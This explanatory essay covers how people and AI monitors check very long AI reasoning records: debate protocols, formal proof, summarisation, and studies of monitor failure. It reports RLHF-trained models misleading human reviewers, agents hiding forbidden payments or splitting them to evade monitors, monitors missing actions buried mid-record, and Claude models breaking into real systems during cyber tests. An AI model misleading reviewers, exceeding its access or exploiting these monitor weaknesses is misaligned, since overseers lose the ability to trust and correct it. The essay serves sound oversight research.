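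This is a strange thing to ask people to predict, and they can fail at it and still follow the mathematics. A reader can work out that James runs 540 meters a week without knowing what made the model write each sentence. Similarly, a mathematician can check that a proof is valid even if the model found it in some other way. Levy and colleagues' result matters more when an overseer wants to know why a model did something. A manager deciding whether an agent deleted the accounts by mistake or on purpose needs to know what actually led to the deletion, and a plausible explanation in the text may not be enough.

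People chose correctly 38% of the time with DeepSeek-R1 but only 21% with Qwen3, which is worse than guessing. Levy and colleagues couldn't repeat the test with Claude or ChatGPT because, like most users, they had no direct access to those models' reasoning.

### People approving wrong answers

An overseer can check whether a model's answer is right without asking what caused it. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested how well people do this under time pressure. They compared models before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to give answers that people rate highly. Reviewers had between three and ten minutes to judge each answer, enough time to read about 700 to 2,400 words.

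The training made models better at convincing the reviewers but no better at the tasks. Reviewers approved wrong answers more often, with false positives rising by 24.1% on questions about long passages and by 18.3% on programming problems. Nobody had trained the models to deceive, but answers that only looked right also earned high ratings, so the models learned to produce more of them.

Reasoning models have changed this somewhat since 2024. Much of their training rewards answers that a computer has checked, such as the correct result of a calculation or a program that passes its tests, so looking convincing doesn't help. But the original problem remains wherever people have to judge the answer, as with a legal argument or a research plan.

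People can still judge a model's work well if they know the subject and the output is short enough. METR's November update included tasks whose answers a computer couldn't check. In one, models had to design an AI evaluation that METR could use in its research, and METR's staff scored the designs. According to Faisal, none was good enough to use, although Claude Opus 5.5 came close. The staff understood well what the designs were for, and they could judge the finished versions without following everything the models had considered.

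The manager with the new billing software can similarly run old invoices through it and compare the totals. This would catch many ordinary errors without the manager having to read the agent's reasoning. It wouldn't catch a change that takes effect only next January, unless the manager thought to test for that.

### Familiar units and unfamiliar ones

Research on chess and memory suggests that reviewers with experience in the subject should cope best with a long record. An experienced programmer who reads that an agent "added a retry with a longer wait after each failure" recognizes a standard technique and can remember it as one chunk. A beginner has to work out what is retrying, why the wait grows and when it stops. Both may read at the same speed, but the programmer has more working memory left to notice that the agent has applied the technique to payments, which could charge a customer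 twice.

The programmer's advantage should shrink when the reasoning contains few familiar units, as the chess master's did when Chase and Simon scattered the pieces at random. This is an inference from research on human memory, and the experiments on chains of thought don't test it. Levy and colleagues found that people with a background in science or engineering did no better than others (28% against 30%), but the problems needed no such expertise. The Riemann proof fits the inference better, because number theorists quickly understood the parts that used methods they knew but got stuck on the long chain of theta lifts.

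A direct test could copy Chase and Simon's design. Researchers would give experts and beginners two chains of thought of equal length, one using standard techniques and the other using equally valid but unfamiliar steps, with an error hidden in each. If the inference is right, experts should find the error in the standard chain far more often than beginners do, but the error in the unfamiliar chain only slightly more often.

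Experts should also find it easier to read a record over several days. Interruptions barely affect chess experts, who store a position in long-term memory and return to it later. A reviewer who knows the field could probably stop on Monday evening and continue on Tuesday without losing the main argument. But this depends on knowing what will matter. If the agent mentions on Monday that it has switched off the nightly backup, and on Thursday that it has overwritten the customer list, the reviewer will see the danger only if they thought Monday's remark was worth remembering.

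Familiarity can also hide errors. According to Halford and colleagues, people can't examine the relations inside a chunk while they treat it as one unit. A programmer who recognizes a standard login check may read its 40 lines as "login check" and move on, even if one line accepts an empty password. A beginner who has to work through every line might find the error, but would take far longer to read the rest of the record.

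## Ways to check reasoning too long for one person to follow

A manager who has until tomorrow to approve the new billing software can't read the agent's whole record, but can have the work checked in other ways. A computer can verify a formal proof about the software, several people can each check one part, or another AI model can look for mistakes.

### Proofs that nobody has read

In 1976, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-color theorem, which says that four colors are enough to color any map so that no two neighboring regions share a color. Part of their proof involved checking more than a thousand cases, which would have taken far too long by hand, so they used a computer.

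The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that the computer-assisted proof of the four-color theorem changed what counts as a proof. Mathematicians expect to be able to survey a proof, which means reading it through and seeing that each step follows, and nobody could survey this one. Tymoczko imagined a community of Martian mathematicians that includes a genius called Simon. After publishing many ordinary proofs, Simon starts to announce results, saying that each proof is too long to include but that he has verified it himself. The others trust him so much that they accept "Simon says" as a method of proof. Tymoczko thought we have better grounds for trusting computers than the Martians have for trusting Simon, but that those grounds are still evidence about how reliable a machine is, as in an experiment. Secco and Pereira (2017) discuss the long dispute that followed and argue that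 some of the supposed problems disappear if we follow Wittgenstein in distinguishing proofs from experiments.

Accepting a model's conclusion after a million tokens of reasoning is much like taking Simon's word. A formal proof is better because a separate program can check every step. Gonthier, who led the formalization of the four-color theorem, notes that people can test the checking program itself by running it on many inputs. Some of the trust therefore still rests on experience, as Tymoczko said, but with one program that has checked many other proofs.

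The checking program can't verify that the theorem states what people meant. Gonthier describes an attempt in 2000 to prove that part of the code behind a proof of the four-color theorem was correct. It succeeded, but it was unclear whether its definition of "correct" was right. The only way to settle that was to formalize the whole proof, so that the final statement was the four-color theorem itself.

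The manager could have the same trouble. Suppose the agent supplies a formal proof that the new software never charges a customer twice for the same invoice. A program that never charges anyone also satisfies that statement. The manager would need further statements saying that the software charges every invoice once, for the right amount, on the right date and with the right tax. For real billing software, these statements might run to hundreds of pages, and a person would have to read them all.

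Formal proof works best when the statement is much shorter than the reasoning. Mathematicians could accept 17 million lines of formal proof about the Riemann hypothesis within a day because the hypothesis is short and they already knew exactly what it meant. Nobody knows how to state in Lean that a research plan is sensible or that an agent acted in good faith.

### Dividing the reading

In 2021, Jeff Wu and colleagues at OpenAI trained a version of GPT-3 to summarize whole novels. The model summarized short passages, then groups of those summaries, and so on until it had one summary of the book. A person could judge any step by comparing a summary with the few pages it came from, without having read the rest of the novel. The method was also necessary because the model's context window was far too small for a novel. Today's leading models no longer need it, but it is still useful to people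 overseeing them.

It doesn't reduce the total amount of reading. If the original text has $L$ tokens and each summary is a fraction $c$ of the length of what it summarizes, then checking every summary means reading

$$L + cL + c^2L + \dots = \frac{L}{1-c}$$

tokens. With a million tokens and summaries a tenth as long, that comes to 1.11 million tokens, or about 58 hours, compared with 52 for reading the original. But more than 200 people could share the work and take about a quarter of an hour each. An overseer could also check a random sample, which is enough to show whether the summaries are generally good. It is a poor way to find a single serious fault. If the fault is in one of 200 passages and the overseer checks 20 of them, there is a 90% chance of missing it.

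Dividing the work fails when an error is visible only by comparing the parts, like the contradiction about the broken lift in the contract dispute. Some AI monitors divide their reading this way. *Stress Testing Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Against Covert Misalignment* (2026) describes a monitor that reads an agent's record in segments, summarizes each one and scores how suspicious it looks. Another layer receives only the summaries, combines them and gives a new score. If two harmless-looking actions are dangerous only together, this layer can detect the danger only if the summaries mention both.

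### Two models and one disputed invoice

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed having two AI models debate an answer in front of a human judge. One model defends the answer and the other attacks it. They narrow the dispute until it is about a point small enough for the judge to check directly.

Suppose eight invoices come to $900, but model A says they come to $940. Model B disputes this. At each step, A has to divide the disputed amount into two parts, and B chooses which part to dispute next:

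| What A claims | What B disputes |
|---|---|
| All eight invoices come to $940 | The total |
| Invoices 1 to 4 come to $450 and invoices 5 to 8 to $490 | Invoices 5 to 8 |
| Invoices 5 and 6 come to $290 and invoices 7 and 8 to $200 | Invoices 5 and 6 |
| Invoice 5 is for $90 and invoice 6 is for $200 | Invoice 6 |

The judge looks at invoice 6, sees that it is for $160, and rules against A. The judge has read one invoice and checked three small additions. A can't avoid this ruling, because if a total is wrong and the additions are right, at least one of the parts must be wrong. Each step halves the number of invoices in dispute, so a million invoices would take about 20 steps.

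Debates about less clear-cut questions could work similarly. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which one model writes a large change to a program and another reviews it. The reviewer says that a certain function gives the wrong result. The first model goes through the function step by step, and the reviewer objects to a step that relies on a software library. The first model cites the library's documentation, and the reviewer replies that the company runs a different version. The judge only has to look up which version the company runs, not understand the whole program.

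In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras prove that, in several settings, the number of human judgments needed to decide a debate can stay the same however much computation the problem takes. A person helping to train a model to write contracts would have to read only a small, fixed number of sentences, whether the contract had ten pages or a thousand. The model defending the right answer would also have to do little more work than it took to find the answer. They extend the result to human judgments that vary at random, and formalize the main theorem for that case in Lean.

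However, the models have to write out the complete argument in advance, in enough detail to answer every plausible objection. For the software, they would have to explain how and why every piece of the code works. They would write far more than in a debate that expands only the disputed steps, even though people would read very little of it.

### Flaws that neither model can find

In the debate about invoices, B could work out which half of the total was wrong, but sometimes a model can tell that an argument is wrong without being able to say where. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem. Beth Barnes described it in 2020 after it came up in experiments that weren't designed to produce it.

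Suppose A claims that a certain 1,000-digit number is prime, when it is actually the product of two large primes. B knows the claim is false, because fast tests can show that a number isn't prime without finding its factors. A argues that no number from 2 up to the square root divides it, and splits this range into two halves. One half must contain a factor, but B can't tell which without factoring the number, which would take far too long with known methods. If B guesses at each step, the chance that the remaining range still contains a factor after ten steps is one in 1,024, and the debate would need more than 1,600 steps to reach a single number.

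In this case B could show the judge the fast test. A long argument that a drug is safe or a program is secure may have no such test, and a judge who sees B repeatedly pick the wrong step may conclude that A is right.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose a different set of rules, called prover-estimator debate. A divides the argument into smaller claims, and B, instead of having to find the flaw, estimates the probability that each one is true. A then has to pick an estimate and say whether it is too high or too low. If A divides the range into 1,000 parts, B can say each part has a 99.9% chance of containing no factor. A doesn't know where the factor is either, so A can't reliably show that any estimate is wrong. B's estimates allow for a factor somewhere in the range, so A's argument fails.

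The drawback is that these rules also reject some correct arguments. If the number really were prime, A's argument would be sound, but B could give the same estimates. The conclusion depends on all 1,000 claims being true. If each claim has a probability $p$ of being true and errors are independent, the probability that all $n$ claims are true is

$$P = p^n$$

The chance that 1,000 independent claims are all true is 37% if each has a 99.9% chance of being true, and 90% if each has a 99.99% chance. Whether to believe the conclusion therefore depends on a difference too small for a person to judge. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call an argument stable if such small changes in the estimates can't overturn it, and their guarantee for honest provers covers only stable arguments. A prover can still win by finding one stable argument for the same conclusion, such as one based on overlapping software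 tests where no single test is essential.

The guarantee against dishonest provers doesn't need stability. An honest estimator can win on average with about as much computation as the dishonest prover uses. If only one guarantee can hold without stability, this seems the better one for safety. But many long proofs lack stability because they depend on every step, so this kind of debate may be least useful for the reasoning that is hardest to follow.

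An earlier version of the paper had an error in its main theorem because of how it defined stability. Three of its authors, Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun, found and corrected the error.

*How to Avoid Debate* (2026) uses one model instead of two. It extends interactive proofs, in which a checker with little computing power questions a much more powerful prover, to calculations that consult an outside source such as human judgment.

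Evidence from real debates is still limited. Brown-Cohen and colleagues see some positive signs, but most of the experiments they cite used language models as both debaters and judges, so those experiments don't show whether a tired person with a deadline would reach the right verdict.

### Reasoning written for a weaker reader

Developers can train models to write reasoning that is easier to check. Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI tried this in 2024 with grade-school mathematics. A small model learned to judge whether solutions were correct, while a larger model wrote solutions in two roles. The larger model earned rewards for convincing the small one of correct solutions in its "helpful" role and of wrong solutions in its "sneaky" role. The sneaky solutions gave the small model practice in spotting subtle mistakes, so that the helpful ones couldn't succeed just by looking convincing.

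People with little time also became better at judging the helpful solutions. But the larger model solved fewer problems than one trained only to get the right answer. If this training also makes stronger models less accurate, companies that compete on accuracy will have a reason not to use it. Models have improved a lot since 2024, and the more recent results in *Monitorability Is Trainable* are encouraging. But clear writing doesn't shorten a long record, so it helps most when the reader needs only a small part of it.

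### AI monitors and long records

Companies increasingly use AI models to read what people can't. A monitor is a model that reads an agent's record and rates how suspicious it looks. Researchers often score monitors by AUC, the chance that the monitor rates a randomly chosen harmful record as more suspicious than a randomly chosen harmless one. Random guessing scores 0.5. The *SHADE Arena Paper*, from 2025, reports an AUC of 0.87 for its best monitor and describes leading models as good at noticing subtle problems that people might miss in a long record.

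Monitors do worse as records get longer. Coding agents often produce records of more than 500,000 tokens, but earlier tests of monitors rarely went beyond 100,000. *Classifier Context Rot* reports tests of Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 on much longer records. The models missed dangerous actions between 2 and 30 times more often when 800,000 tokens of harmless activity came first. (A thirtyfold increase is possible only if the model missed at most about 3% of the actions in short records.)

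Models were worst at detecting the dangerous action when it was in the middle of the record. Models in 2023 had the same weakness when they answered questions from 20 documents. With 500,000 harmless tokens before the action and 100,000 after it, a model that didn't reason first caught only 5% of the subtle actions. Claude Opus 4.6 did much better when it reasoned at length. Checking the record at several points also helped, while repeated reminders of what to look for helped only with obvious actions.

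Yang, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Paranoid Monitors*, found a different kind of failure at much shorter lengths. An agent had to read a user's emails, work out how much money the user owed to friends, and pay them. Claude models scored each record from 1 (harmless) to 5 (very suspicious). Yang and colleagues made matching pairs of records that differed only in the violation, such as a payment to "jake.thompsom" instead of "jake.thompson", and measured the difference between the average scores:

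$$\Delta = \mu_{\text{malicious}} - \mu_{\text{benign}}$$

With Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the monitor, the difference shrank to about zero once the records exceeded 50,000 tokens. Monitors sometimes rated the harmless records as more suspicious than the harmful ones.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 is also the model that answered every question about a single drug fact correctly with its 200,000-token window almost full. It could find a fact in a long text when asked, but couldn't reliably judge a record a quarter as long when it had to decide which facts mattered. Monitors therefore seem to share models' main weakness with long inputs, which is that they search much better than they reason.

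Yang and colleagues got much better results by dividing the job between two models. One copied the relevant facts from the record into a list, which they call a ledger, and the other judged only the ledger. The difference in scores rose to more than 1.5 for most kinds of violation in the longest records. The ledger also helped when an agent split one forbidden payment into several smaller ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 often refused to assess such records at all, apparently because it mistook the question for a request to help with money laundering. Asking it for a neutral list of payments avoided this, though the second model sometimes missed the violation because of the neutral wording.

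A ledger has the same limitation as an investigator's cards. Yang and colleagues wrote separate instructions for each of their four kinds of violation, so the first model knew what to copy. An overseer who doesn't know what might go wrong can't write such instructions.

Other research supports the idea that monitors can do better when they read less. *How does information access affect LLM monitors' ability to detect sabotage?* finds that monitors often perform better with less information, and describes a similar method in which one monitor picks out passages and another scores them. *No One Monitor Fits All* compares five models and five ways of monitoring. The agent's own reasoning could mislead judges, and the best average results came from a debate in which the judge saw the debaters' arguments but not the agent's record. This method raised GPT-4o's AUC by 0.31, while GPT-5 did well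 enough by reading the record directly. Stronger models may therefore need less of this help, at least with records as long as those tested.

Averages also hide large differences between monitors. *The Oversight Gap* (2026) reports tests of seven models on records of 2 to 64 turns. When a record contained nothing that could distinguish good behavior from bad, accuracy was between 49.6% and 50.3% at every length. When monitors got a second record for comparison and a rule to apply, most of them coped with longer records. But two did barely better than guessing with long records, even though their scores with short ones had been almost perfect and showed no sign of a problem.

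Many of these monitors are now out of date. GPT-6 Astra is far better than GPT-5.4 at finding the right item in a long text, so it would probably miss fewer isolated actions. It might not be better at detecting harm that is visible only when a monitor combines many steps. *Classifier Context Rot* tested only actions that took up a short stretch of the record.

### Monitoring inside an AI company

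A monitor can only check the records it is given. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company found these incidents through an AI-run search of about 141,000 records. The search missed a set of records from other tests with internet access, which contained a fourth incident. Anthropic came across this set in August while collecting records to share with METR.

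Anthropic then searched about 481 million records. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and passed 9.2 million records to Claude for review. At one minute per record, a person working 2,000 hours a year would need about 4,000 years to read the full set and 77 years for the records Claude reviewed. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. Only AI could have covered so much material, but a better monitor would not have prevented the original mistake, because the monitor never received the missing records.

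People review very little of the text that monitors check. Anthropic's monitoring of its own use of its models covers roughly half of the text its agents process, according to its *Risk Report* (August 2026). A second stage removes false alarms, after which about 50 records a week go to human researchers. The second stage is necessary because serious problems are rare. Suppose a monitor checks a million records, of which ten are harmful, and wrongly flags 2% of the rest. Reviewing the roughly 20,000 false alarms at 50 a week would take almost eight years. But if the second stage wrongly dismisses one of the ten harmful records, no person will see it.

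METR has assessed how much confidence this monitoring deserves. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) considered Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from models pursuing goals their developers didn't intend was low. Their best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough to cause such harm, not because of safeguards or training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

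Jurkovic and colleagues' review was fairly brief and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they didn't test the monitoring themselves. Anthropic could veto publication but removed nothing, and the conclusions didn't change while Anthropic reviewed them. If Jurkovic and colleagues are right that the risk is low mainly because capabilities are limited, the quality of monitoring will matter more as models improve.
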